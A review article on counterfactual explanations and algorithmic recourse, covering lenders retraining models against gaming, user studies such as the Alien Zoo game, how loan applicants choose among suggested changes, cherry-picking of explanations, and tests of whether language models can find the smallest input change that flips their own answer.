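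The researchers refitted each model to data in which a third of the people had followed the advice. In one setting, which used college records to predict students' first-year grade-point averages, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for both nearest-input advice and ordinary causal recourse. It stayed the same for improvement-focused recourse, both there and in five simulated settings. However, the researchers had chosen the costs so that ordinary methods would change an effect, and each setting had just one cause and one effect. The responses in the college setting also came from linear equations fitted to an assumed causal diagram, not from students acting on advice.

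A lender can also cancel the benefit of real improvement. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) describes a lender that changes its model to offset the effect of its advice. The same customers get loans as before, but some must first lower their risk of default. A lender with a fixed number of loans to give may have to raise its threshold as applicants improve. König and colleagues also acknowledge this possibility in their 2021 paper.

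### Retraining until the model stops changing

A lender may have to refit its model more than once, because each new model leads to new advice. In a July 2026 paper, Avasarala and colleagues study a lender that retrains repeatedly. They assume the lender knows how each action affects both the features and the outcome. Their example of gaming is opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

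The lender's model is a weighted sum of the features. Each applicant takes the action that best balances a higher score against effort, and a parameter κ determines how strongly people respond. Under the paper's assumptions, the best action depends on the model's weights but not on the applicant's record. The advice therefore shifts everyone by the same amount, including people who already had high scores. The lender then refits its model to the shifted population, which changes the weights and therefore the advice.

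A model is stable if refitting it after people have responded to it gives the same model. A stable model may not be the optimal model, which has the smallest error on the population that results from its own use.

A case with one feature shows how retraining can succeed or fail. Suppose the feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and initially equals the outcome, but raising it leaves the outcome unchanged. If effort is the square of the change, a model with weight w leads everyone to raise the feature by κw/2. The weight that then minimises the squared error is

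1 / (1 + (κw/2)²)

With κ = 2, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settles at 0.68. With κ = 6, it eventually alternates between 0.87 and 0.13. If raising the feature raised the outcome by the same amount, the weight would stay at 1 for any κ.

Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated refitting approaches a stable model if κ is below a certain limit. The limit is lower when actions take little effort or causal links amplify their effects. They assume that effort grows with the square of the action and that the error measure is smooth and sufficiently curved. A similar limit applies when each round adjusts the weights by only a small step. If the error measure meets one further condition, the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most proportional to κ.

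The instability in the one-feature case depends on the scoring formula having no constant term, and the paper's formula has none either. With a constant, the lender could subtract the shift and leave the weight at 1. Everyone would then raise the feature by κ/2, and nobody's score would change.

The researchers tested both procedures on simulated loan applications with seven features and on the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, which they condensed into six features. On the simulated loans, full refitting settled quickly for small values of κ but never settled at 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwanese data, it settled within a few rounds for every κ they tried. The proof covers only values below about 0.00000001, so it explains little of this success. At the κ values they tested, the stable model had a smaller error than one trained to ignore people's responses, and the advantage grew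 with κ. The stable model was also close to the best model found by a long random search.

The paper concludes that taking causal responses into account reduces the incentive to game, but its experiments measure prediction error, not gaming. They could hardly have detected gaming, because in both datasets the researchers calculated the outcome from the applicants' own features. Neither dataset therefore contains a feature that merely reflects the outcome, as symptoms do in the hospital example. For the Taiwanese clients, the researchers replaced the recorded defaults with a predicted probability.

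The printed formulas also appear to be reversed. The lender's model treats higher scores as better, but the simulated loan score generally falls as income and savings rise, and the Taiwanese score is apparently the probability of default. If the researchers ran the experiments with these formulas, the simulated applicants were becoming worse credit risks to raise their scores.

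## The Alien Zoo experiment: closest changes against realistic ones

Simulations of recourse assume that people understand the advice and follow it exactly, but researchers seldom check this. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reports that only about 7% of papers on counterfactual explanations compare methods in tests with users. One exception is *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), which compared the closest changed input with one restricted to realistic cases. The researchers expected people to learn more from the realistic ones, but people learned more from the closest ones.

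### The game and its hidden rule

In November 2021, Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. In the game, each person kept a pack of imaginary aliens called shubs. In each of 12 rounds, the player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, then saw the pack grow or shrink. Nobody told the players which plants mattered. They earned $4 each, and the ten best earned another $2.

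The game had six blocks of two rounds. After each block, a screen showed the player's last two meals and, next to each, another meal that would have had a better result. Half the players saw the closest counterfactual. The other half saw counterfactuals taken only from the model's training data, a common way of making them plausible. If a meal was already about as good as possible, the player saw a message saying so.

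Under the hidden rule, each leaf of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. A decision tree with at most four levels learned this rule from examples and predicted a growth rate between 0 and 2 for each meal. The pack started with ten shubs, and the game multiplied its size by the predicted rate but never let it fall below two.

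Suppose a player chose three leaves of plant 2, four of plant 4 and two of plant 5. Plant 2 would not help, because neither condition holds. Removing two leaves of plant 4 would make plant 2 help, so the closest counterfactual could be that change alone. If the training data did not include the resulting meal, a player in the other group would see a different meal, which might also change the amounts of plants 1 and 3.

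Kuhl and colleagues reasoned that repeatedly seeing real training examples would give players a more accurate idea of the data. They predicted that these players would build larger packs, decide faster, identify the relevant plants better and find the explanations more useful. They predicted no difference in how well players understood the explanations, since both kinds of explanation looked the same on screen.

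### Larger packs, but no better understanding

The researchers excluded 26 people for rushing, failing attention checks or giving repetitive answers, under rules they had set in advance. That left 40 players in the closest group and 34 in the realistic group.

The closest group's packs grew more. The main test was whether the gap between the groups changed over the 12 rounds, and it did (F(11, 792) = 2.12, p = .017). A result at least this strong would occur 1.7% of the time if the type of explanation made no difference. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation that other effects left unexplained (partial η² = 0.029). Averaged over all rounds, the groups did not differ significantly (p = .112). They diverged only in the last two rounds, by 0.69 and then 1.10 standard deviations.

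The evidence for round 11 is weaker than the paper suggests. The t statistics printed for rounds 11 and 12 appear to be swapped, because the larger one is beside the larger p-value. If the statistic for round 11 is 2.53, its p-value of .012 is not corrected for testing 12 rounds, although the paper states that all such comparisons are. The corrected value would be about .14, which is not significant. The difference in round 12 would remain significant.

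None of the other measures differed significantly between the groups. Both groups made faster decisions after the first round, with no sign that either kind of explanation helped more (p = .630). The table shows the results of the questionnaire that followed the game. The first two rows show the number of correct answers out of five, and the rest show average ratings from 1 to 5.

| Question | Closest | Realistic | p |
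|---|---|---|---|
| Which plants mattered? | 2.85 | 3.21 | .255 |
| Which plants did not matter? | 3.13 | 3.18 | .643 |
| The explanations helped me increase the pack | 3.70 | 3.64 | .968 |
| I could use the explanations | 3.78 | 3.61 | .513 |
| They would help other people | 3.75 | 3.65 | .631 |
| I understood them | 3.98 | 4.12 | .200 |
| I needed support to understand them | 3.20 | 3.15 | .890 |
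| Their timing was good | 4.10 | 4.15 | 1.000 |
| I found inconsistencies | 2.68 | 2.85 | .480 |

Random answers would get 2.5 plants right on average. The realistic group beat that score on both questions, but the closest group beat it only on the question about irrelevant plants. The players with larger packs were therefore no better at explaining what made a pack grow. With only 74 players, the study could easily have missed small differences in the answers. Kuhl and colleagues also note that the questionnaire had not been validated on a large scale.

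### What the difference in pack size means

Because the game multiplied the pack in each round, a few players could have a large effect on a group's average. A player who found a meal that doubled the pack two rounds before another player did would finish with four times as many shubs, all else being equal. A companion paper, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), describes a version of the game that adds or removes up to ten shubs per round instead, so that a few very large packs cannot dominate the results. Multiplication also makes packs vary much more in late rounds than in early ones. The statistical model assumes equal variation, so it probably overstates the certainty of the difference in round 12.

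A player could also build a large pack without learning the rule. A meal of six leaves of every plant would be among the best available, because it would meet the condition for plant 5 and provide as much of plant 2 as possible. In the companion paper's version, a sixth leaf of plant 2 no longer helped. Players could also copy the meals shown on the feedback screen.

The realistic meals were not especially typical, either. The researchers generated a dataset containing every possible meal 100 times, then trained the model on a sample of 10,922 rows, enough to cover at most a third of the possible meals. They used a small sample so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. If the sample was random, the meals in it were no more normal for shubs than the meals left out. The realistic group got advice that was further from their own choices and no more informative about what shubs usually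 eat, so the experiment mainly tests whether extra distance makes learning harder.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that newcomers to an alien world can't judge what is likely there, so an alternative seems plausible to them if it resembles what they did. They add that a near miss may motivate people, and that large differences may be harder to take in. Another possible explanation is that it's easier to tell which plant made the difference when only one changes than when four change at once. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers say the result needs confirmation in larger studies.

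### Whether counterfactuals help people learn at all

The companion paper compares closest counterfactuals with no explanation, in two experiments with 45 people each. The first used a harder rule, requiring the right amounts of both plant 4 and plant 5. Without counterfactuals, every player in the analysis finished with the minimum of two shubs, while the average pack grew among players who had them. The second experiment dropped the condition for plant 5. Some players without explanations now improved, but those with counterfactuals were ahead from round 5. Players with counterfactuals were not significantly better at identifying the relevant plants, with 3.18 correct answers against 3.00. Only they saw better meals that they could copy, so pack size is again a weak measure of understanding.

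Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used a task where copying was impossible. They asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge a driver to be over the legal alcohol limit. After each of 40 practice cases, one group read a counterfactual, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, for example, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third group read only the verdict. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

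Over both parts, people were right in 63.6% of cases with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with the verdict alone. Out of 40 answers, people given counterfactuals got about two more right than those given the verdict alone, which was a significant difference, and about one more than those given causal explanations, which was not. People nevertheless found counterfactuals clearly more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations.

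The same researchers published a larger study the following year, *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2023). *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study included over 330 people in two experiments, and that counterfactuals improved their predictions more than causal explanations or no explanation did. Given the earlier result, the advantage over causal explanations is probably small.

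The type of feature also mattered. In the 2022 experiment, people improved between the two parts on cases about the driver's gender or whether the driver had eaten, but not on cases about weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. This happened whichever explanation they had read. Most search methods treat changes of category and changes of number alike, although people may find changes of category easier to learn from.

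A newer experiment bears on the objection that a single changed input reveals only one point on the other side of the model's boundary. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model's prediction. One group also saw a single counterfactual, showing changes that would have lowered the predicted price by 50,000. A second group saw a range of values for each feature that would have had the same effect. A third saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and a fourth saw no explanation.

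Only the people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those who saw no explanation. For single counterfactuals, the improvement fell just short of significance (p = .079). The kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior. When participants later predicted the model's output by themselves, no group did better than the rest. The better estimates may have come from relying more on the prediction on the screen, especially since the people who had seen ranges were also more willing to let the model decide in the last part of the experiment.

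### Counterfactuals that people make themselves

Delaney and colleagues instead asked people to produce counterfactuals. They showed 42 people handwritten digits that a neural network had misread, such as a 5 it had labelled a 3, and asked them to edit the image so that the network would read it correctly. Five more people did the same with simple sketches. The researchers then compared these edits with the output of four programs, including one based on the 2017 formula.

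People's edits were larger and more meaningful than minimal changes, and brought the image closer to a typical example of the correct class. They already knew what a 5 looks like, but Alien Zoo players didn't know what a good meal for shubs looks like, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict. People also wanted the network to get the answer right and didn't know how small a change would be enough, so a bolder 5 was the safer choice. Delaney and colleagues measured how human edits differ from machine edits, but not which edits help other people understand the network. Someone might draw a typical 5 and still learn more about the network from seeing the smallest visible change that corrects its mistake.

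### From shubs to loans and medicine

Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusions to newcomers exploring an unfamiliar system. They point out that players could make any change they liked and that changing one plant never affected another. Loan applicants can't change everything about their situation, and changing one thing, such as their job, can affect others, such as their income.

In lending, the main reason for wanting realistic counterfactuals is that an applicant may be unable to achieve the nearest input. That reason did not apply in the zoo, where every meal was equally easy to provide. Loan applicants also know enough about money and careers to notice when an explanation describes an impossible person, but no combination of leaves could seem absurd to a player. Players could also test an idea within seconds, and do so 12 times, while an applicant may have to wait months to try again.

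In medicine, another danger is that people will trust a model that is wrong. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactual explanations did not help participants predict the right treatment better, and participants followed the app's advice even when it was incorrect. The Alien Zoo could not reveal this problem, because the meals on the feedback screen came from the same model that determined whether the pack grew.

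Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested something closer to recourse in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. In their first experiment, 100 people acted as career advisers to students whom a model had rejected for an internship. They chose up to four courses for each student, aiming for acceptance in as few semesters as possible. The model used each student's skills but not the timing of the courses. The advisers saw the nearest skill profile that the model would accept for some students, and a ranked list of the three most important skills for others.

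Both kinds of explanation led to acceptance about equally often, in 78.5% of cases with the nearest profile and 77.2% with the list. When the courses for the nearest profile fitted the timetable, successful plans took an average of 2.00 semesters with the profile and 2.08 with the list. When they did not fit, plans took 2.90 semesters with the profile and 2.47 with the list, although a two-semester plan was always available. Most advisers had copied the nearest profile exactly. Copying the suggested meal did not disadvantage players in the zoo, but copying the profile here delayed students by nearly half a semester on average.

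## Choosing among several valid explanations: a study of loan decisions

The career advisers lost time because the screen showed them only one of the skill profiles that the model would have accepted. Refused loan applicants are usually in a similar position. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists what ten counterfactual programs returned for one person in an Australian credit dataset, and the answers vary widely. Requiring the fewest changes does not settle which answer to give, because several can tie. Lim, Prade and Richard (2025), in *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, searched 12 datasets for records that had a different outcome from a given record but differed from it in as few features as possible. They found an average of at least two such records per case in every dataset, and an average of six in one about chess.

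The answers can also change when a lender retrains its model. The bank that adds salary to five times the balance, with a threshold of $225,000, could tell its applicant to save another $5,000. Suppose a second model is equally accurate overall, but adds salary to four times the balance and requires $200,000. Her score would be 75,000 + 4 × 25,000 = $175,000, so she would need to save another $6,250. If she saved only $5,000, her score would still be $5,000 below the second model's threshold.

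Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, explained a random forest's decisions with DiCE, a program that copies randomly chosen values from the training data into a record until the decision changes. Repeating the search with new random choices affected the average number of changed features more than retraining the forest did.

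### What people choose between two valid changes

Choudhury and colleagues tested which measure best predicts the change a person would prefer to make. They invented 100,000 loan applications with five features: income, credit score, loan amount, education and type of employer. They approved the half that scored higher on a scoring rule, then trained a decision tree that reproduced 99% of these decisions. For each refused application, they listed the 15 nearest changes that would have led to approval.

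They measured proximity relative to each feature's range, as Karimi and colleagues had. Incomes ran from $10,000 to $500,000 and loans from $1,000 to $50,000, so a $10,000 raise counted exactly as much as borrowing $1,000 less. Few people would find these equally hard, so the researchers also computed a weighted version, which multiplies each change by their own estimate of how hard that feature is to change.

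In the pilot, 20 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw 20 loan refusals, each with two possible changes, and chose the change they found more acceptable. They chose the nearer change in 64% of cases and the one that altered fewer features in about 69%. The researchers' weights predicted only 36% of choices, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The 64% and the 36% are a single result. The researchers used only pairs in which one change was nearer and the other had the lower weighted distance, so every choice that agreed with one measure counted against the other. Because they left out pairs on which the measures agreed, the figures don't measure how often people prefer the nearer of two changes in general. Different weights would also have produced different pairs and a different score for proximity. The 69% comes from the same selected pairs.

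The participants' reasons are more informative. One participant would rather move from the private sector to a government job than borrow less, which went against the researchers' weights. Two others ranked the five features by how they felt about changing them. Both put the loan amount first, but one put the credit score second and the other put it last, so no fixed set of weights could suit both.

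### Learning what a change costs one person

For the main study, the researchers recruited 43 people through student mailing lists, personal contacts and social media. The results cover the 41 who completed both one-hour video interviews. In the first interview, each person imagined 25 separate loan refusals and chose between two changes for each one.

The researchers turned these choices into personal weights with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each feature i a strength βᵢ, so that the probability of preferring a change in feature i to a change in feature j is

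exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

If someone prefers changing the loan amount to changing income three times out of four, the loan amount's strength exceeds income's by ln 3, or about 1.1, before a correction that pulls the estimates towards zero. The method penalizes changes to features with lower strength more heavily. It counts how often the person prefers to change each feature but ignores the size of the changes, so the weight for income may be misleading if the person accepts small increases in income but rejects large ones.

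In the second interview, each participant saw 15 new pairs of changes. In each pair, one change was nearer by plain distance, and the other was nearer under the participant's own weights. Participants chose the change favored by their own weights in 80.2% of cases. Thirty-one of the 41 did so in at least 70% of their pairs, and only two chose the change nearer by plain distance more often than not. Plain distance had done better than the researchers' weights in the pilot, but it did much worse against participants' own weights. Another ten pairs tested whether participants preferred round numbers, such as an income of $5,500 instead of $5,257.29, but they showed no such preference.

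In the remaining nine scenarios, the interviewers looked for limits on the changes participants would make. If a participant preferred raising her income from $5,000 to $5,500 over reducing her loan from $10,000 to $9,000, the interviewer increased the raise step by step until she switched to the smaller loan or rejected both. One participant would not aim for a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments. Another could not earn over 20% more without changing jobs. A switch is weaker evidence of a limit than a rejection, because someone may prefer the smaller loan but still be willing to work for a large raise. The interviewers therefore asked participants for their reasons, to distinguish a preference from a limit.

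Choudhury and colleagues combined these results in a two-stage model of choice. The model first discards every option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then predicts that she will choose the remaining option with the lowest distance under her own weights. They report that it predicted 84% of choices (27 of 32). The nine scenarios produced 369 cases, but in the other 337 at most one option was acceptable, so there was no choice to predict.

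With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 93%, even if all the choices were independent. The result is therefore no evidence that the two-stage model predicts better than personal weights alone, which matched 80.2% of choices in the 15 pairs. It also cannot support the first stage, because both options passed that stage in all 32 cases. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they built and tested the model on the same data. The 337 excluded cases may matter more because, if the interviewers identified the limits correctly, those limits usually settled the choice before anyone compared distances.

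### Asking people before the search

An applicant could simply state her limits, as Choudhury and colleagues suggest. Budde and colleagues, whose simulations showed how quickly recourse disappears when people can act on fewer features, also studied how a program could use such statements. The applicant might sort the features into those she can and cannot change, rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. The program then has to turn her answers into weights. For a feature ranked s out of n, where rank 1 is the easiest, their formula amounts to

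weight = lowest + (highest − lowest) × ((s − 1)/(n − 1))^α

With four features and weights from 1 to 7, α = 1 gives weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7, while α = 2 gives 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7. The applicant's ranking of the features is the same in both cases, but the designer's choice of α determines how much harder the third feature is to change than the second.

Budde and colleagues gave each simulated loan applicant a random ranking of how hard the features were to act on, then repeated the exhaustive search. When the search ignored the rankings, 61% of applicants received a recommendation to act on a feature they found hardest. Weighting the search by the rankings lowered this to between 39% and 49%, depending on α, and the search succeeded for as many people as before. In a faster method using neural networks, weighting lowered the figure from 85% to between 3% and 4%, but the share of recommendations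 that were plausible dropped from 89% to between 53% and 63%.

Ranking features therefore doesn't replace asking applicants which ones they cannot change. Even the exhaustive search might recommend changing the feature at the bottom of an applicant's list when she cannot change it at all.

Ignoring limits on what each person can change can also hide inequality between groups. In another simulation, each person could change only two features. Race was a random label that affected neither the other features nor the decision. But the researchers gave 90% of white applicants, and only 5% of the others, a profile that made them more likely to be able to change their income and savings than the amount and length of the loan. Recourse then became harder and less plausible for some groups, especially non-white women. A search that assumed everyone could change all four features did not reveal the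 racial gap. Because the researchers built the inequality into the data, the simulation shows that an audit could miss such a gap, but it does not show that one exists among real borrowers.

### Ranking the options or showing several

A lender that doesn't want to question its customers can rank the options by a general criterion. Lim and colleagues rank equally small changes by "counterfactual power". Each of their counterfactuals is a real record whose outcome differs from the person's. Its power is the number of records that differ from it in outcome and are at least as close to it as the person's record is.

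One example is modelled on the COMPAS data. A white man under 25 has a medium risk score, and two people with low scores each differ from him in just two features. The first is a black woman under 25, whose record is as close to those of two other people with medium scores as it is to his. The second is a white woman over 45, for whom there is only one other such person. The first is chosen as the explanation because she has a power of 3 and the second has a power of 2. This explanation is useless as advice, because the man would need a different sex and race, but he might want to know it if he were contesting the score.

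In samples of 1,000 records from each of the 12 datasets, usually more than 80% of records had a single top-ranked explanation. The second-ranked explanation's power was at least a fifth lower on average. The ranking thus breaks ties, but Lim and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether people find the top-ranked explanations helpful.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) also defends ranking, arguing that having many explanations is "not necessarily problematic" because a program can take account of their relevance. In a study of Facebook data, the paper measured relevance by the number of Likes. Ranking by relevance helps only if the lender and the applicant have similar ideas of what is relevant.

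The alternative is to show several changes and let the applicant choose, as Wachter and colleagues had already suggested. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reviews methods for producing varied sets and discusses how these sets can serve needs the provider cannot observe. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes pooling the output of several methods and letting people choose by making their own trade-offs.

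People seem to like having several suggestions, though the evidence is weak. In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) asked 135 people to judge two explanations of the same prediction. The first contained five suggestions from CARE, a program that optimizes for several goals at once, and the second contained one suggestion from the 2017 method. CARE's explanation was preferred by 113 people, but this may be because it had more suggestions, because its suggestions were better, or because they saw it first.

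Ratings also depended on what was being predicted. The 66 people who judged predictions about whether a student would pass a course rated CARE significantly higher throughout, while the 69 who judged predictions about income rated it significantly higher only for the number and variety of its suggestions. Spreitzer and colleagues point out that the 2017 method often changed only age, suggesting that failing students should be younger and low earners older. Participants may have found the second suggestion more acceptable because people get older anyway.

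Interactive tools let applicants try out changes. Credit Karma, a personal finance company, offers one for credit scores. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider interactive tools and diverse sets of explanations promising, but expect companies to resist them because people could use enough of the answers to reconstruct the model. For a simple model, two answers may be enough. Suppose the applicant knows that the bank uses a weighted sum of salary and savings. If she hears that either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings would get her the loan, she can work out that a dollar of savings counts five times as much as a dollar of salary, and what total she needs. Reconstructing a large neural network would take far more answers.

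### The lender's discretion

A lender that shows only a few changes must choose which ones. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives the lender a new kind of power over applicants, who cannot see what it left out. Even an honest lender makes choices that affect the explanation, such as which data to use to scale each feature.

The same problem arises under US credit law, which requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, in practice no more than four. The official commentary suggests two ways to find these reasons, and the lender may choose either. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 10 points for income and 5 for length of employment. If those who just passed average 25 and 15, her largest shortfall is in income.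 If all applicants average 20 and 18, it is in length of employment.

The lender also chooses the foil. An applicant may want a loan only at a low interest rate, but the lender could explain how to qualify for one at a higher rate. She might not realise that a cheaper loan was possible, or that it required different changes. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most.

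Leaving a feature out of an explanation can also mislead a loan applicant. If the explanation mentions only income, she may take a better-paid job without knowing that the model also counts her time with her current employer. The new job resets that time to zero, so the lender may refuse her again.

To choose well for her, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because an explanation meant to give people more control would require them to give up privacy. They accept that people sometimes benefit from such an exchange, as when they confide in a lawyer. But a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interest and a lender does not, so Barocas and colleagues suggest considering a similar duty for companies that explain their decisions. They also want companies to disclose how they generate explanations, and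 researchers to study which changes have worked for earlier applicants.

Budde and colleagues' questions would require less private information, since an applicant who cannot raise her income can say so without giving the reason. The lender would still have discretion, because it would choose the interest rate and the formula that turns her answers into weights.

### Hiding one explanation behind another

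Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that does not rank first under the provider's own criterion. In their example, a lender called Bob tells a refused applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He knows she would also have got it if his records had listed her as male. Bob has said he prefers explanations with fewer changes, so he should have given her the second explanation.

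He could avoid the charge by choosing his criterion after seeing the candidates. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job earns €25,000. The table shows two changes that would get her a loan.

| Change | Features changed | Straight-line distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

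A lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender can claim to use distance, which is a perfectly respectable measure.

Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch a provider who avoids explanations that change sex, relationship or marital status. They used census records and gave the auditor the provider's code, including the settings for its random choices. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, checking ten people was enough to show that some explanations were not the nearest available. When it claimed to minimise the number of changes, checking the same ten people exposed no discrepancies, because many candidate explanations tied. The auditor had to check 100 people to find eight discrepancies.

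Average quality scores were even less useful to an auditor, who could not tell deliberate selection from chance using the averages alone. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature, while the other could not change the sensitive ones. The restricted run needed fewer changes on average in 25 pairs. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first change that works, so ruling out some features can lead it to a shorter answer.

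Better search methods would remove some of this freedom. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) reports manipulating four common methods and calls for guarantees that a method has found the best answer. Solver-based methods such as MACE can give that guarantee to any chosen precision, but only for a stated distance measure, and the provider could still choose that measure after seeing the results.

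Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that providers publish their settings and commit to their random choices in advance, and that each industry agree on standard measures. Even then, an auditor who reproduces an explanation cannot know what else the provider tried and discarded.

A common measure would conflict with Choudhury and colleagues' finding that participants disagreed about which changes were hard. Standardising the questions lenders ask applicants, instead of the weights, could reconcile the two. The lender would record the applicant's limits and preferences before searching, and an auditor could check that its advice followed from them. An industry standard would also have to fix how answers are converted to weights, or the lender could adjust α until it got the result it wanted.

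Detecting discrimination can be easier than detecting cherry-picking. An auditor with access to Bob's model could run the feature-based test for direct discrimination on Alice's record without knowing how Bob selects his explanations. But Alice cannot run the test herself, and Bob's explanation gives her no reason to ask for it.

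## Testing whether language models can find the smallest change that flips their answer

A lender that explains its decisions normally runs a separate program to search for counterfactuals. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text, can answer questions in ordinary language, so someone who gets a decision from one can instead ask it what would have changed its answer. This is quick and needs no special tools, but to answer correctly the model has to predict how it would respond to an input it hasn't received.

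### Searching for text edits with a separate program

In earlier work on text, one system made the decision and a separate one searched for the change that would flip it. Ross, Marasović and Peters (*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, 2020) explain a fixed model's prediction by searching for a small edit to the text that changes the prediction to a chosen foil. In their example, a model reads a letter and predicts that Ann will travel to Linda's home by train. To explain why the model predicted "by train" and not "on foot", their program edits the letter so that Linda's family will meet Ann at her home on foot instead of at the train station.

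The program calculates which words influence the prediction most and blanks out some of them. A second language model, trained for this purpose, fills the gaps with text that suits the foil. The program then runs the first model on the result to see whether the prediction has changed, and uses binary search to find how much of the text it needs to blank out.

The edits changed the prediction for all 5,000 film reviews in one test and for over 91% of the passages in a reading-comprehension test. They were fairly large, amounting to about 17% of the words in a review and a third of those in a passage. Smaller edits might have worked, but there are far too many possible texts to check.

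### Grids where the nearest change is known

The same difficulty affects tests of counterfactuals that models write themselves. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes asking a model to reverse the sentiment of a paragraph with as few edits as possible. A researcher can check whether the edited paragraph flips the model's answer, but not whether a smaller edit would also have flipped it.

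Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem by using inputs with only a few possible values. They asked seven models three kinds of question:

- whether a person earns over $50,000, given one of 80 ages and one of 24 levels of education (1,920 combinations);
- whether a house costs over $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations);
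- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations).

Because each model judged every combination, the researchers knew exactly where its answers changed. They compared its counterfactuals only with those answers, so it didn't matter whether the model was right about incomes or house prices.

After each answer, the researchers asked the model to revise the data so that it would have given the other answer. They used two prompts, both of which listed the values each feature could take. The first asked for any revision that would change the answer. The second asked for the smallest one, which would fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how the researchers would measure the change.

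The researchers tested validity by looking up the answer the model had given for the revised data in a separate conversation. In the original conversation, the model might have given the desired answer simply because it had just written a counterfactual meant to produce it.

Distance here is Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and then averages over all features. Suppose a model values a house with 8,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors at more than $1.5 million, and the nearest house that it values at less than that has 7,000 square feet and is otherwise the same. Areas range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance between the two houses is (1,000/9,500)/4 = 0.026.

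If the model instead proposes a house with 2,000 square feet and one bedroom, bathroom and floor, the distance is

(6,000/9,500 + 2/4 + 1/3 + 1/3)/4 = 0.450

The excess distance is the difference between the two, 0.42 in this case. A value of 1 would be the distance between opposite corners of the grid. If the model proposes 7,500 square feet, its counterfactual is invalid and has no excess distance. An exact match is a valid counterfactual at the smallest possible distance.

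### Valid or close, but seldom both

The table gives averages across the seven models. In each cell, the first figure is for the prompt that didn't ask for a small change, and the second is for the one that did.

| Questions | Valid | Excess distance when valid | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% / 36% | 0.13 / 0.02 | 8.5% / 18.1% |
| House prices | 96% / 20% | 0.36 / 0.03 | under 0.1% / 12.4% |
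| Heart disease | 98% / 27% | 0.36 / 0.02 | 0.1% / 14.4% |

With the first prompt, OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time but overshot by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When it had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the grid, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. That answer is acceptable because the prompt required only a change that works, but the user learns almost nothing from it about where the model's prediction changes.

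With the second prompt, most changes were too small to alter the answer. Exact matches rose from 2.9% to 14.9% on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any of the three kinds of question. Mayne and colleagues describe a trade-off between validity and minimality that no model avoided.

The small excess distances in the second setting are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. The average includes only valid counterfactuals, and a tiny change is valid only if the original input was close to the boundary. Across the three grids, about half of the valid counterfactuals were exact matches. A program that always changed a house's area by one step of 500 square feet would do even better on this measure, because no smaller change exists in that grid and every valid counterfactual it produced would be an exact match. The researchers did not compare the models with such a simple rule.

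### Ruling out simpler explanations

To test whether the wording of the prompts caused the pattern, the researchers had o3 write 20 versions of each prompt and tried them on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with the house-price questions. None of the versions produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. Adding randomness to the models' answers also made little difference.

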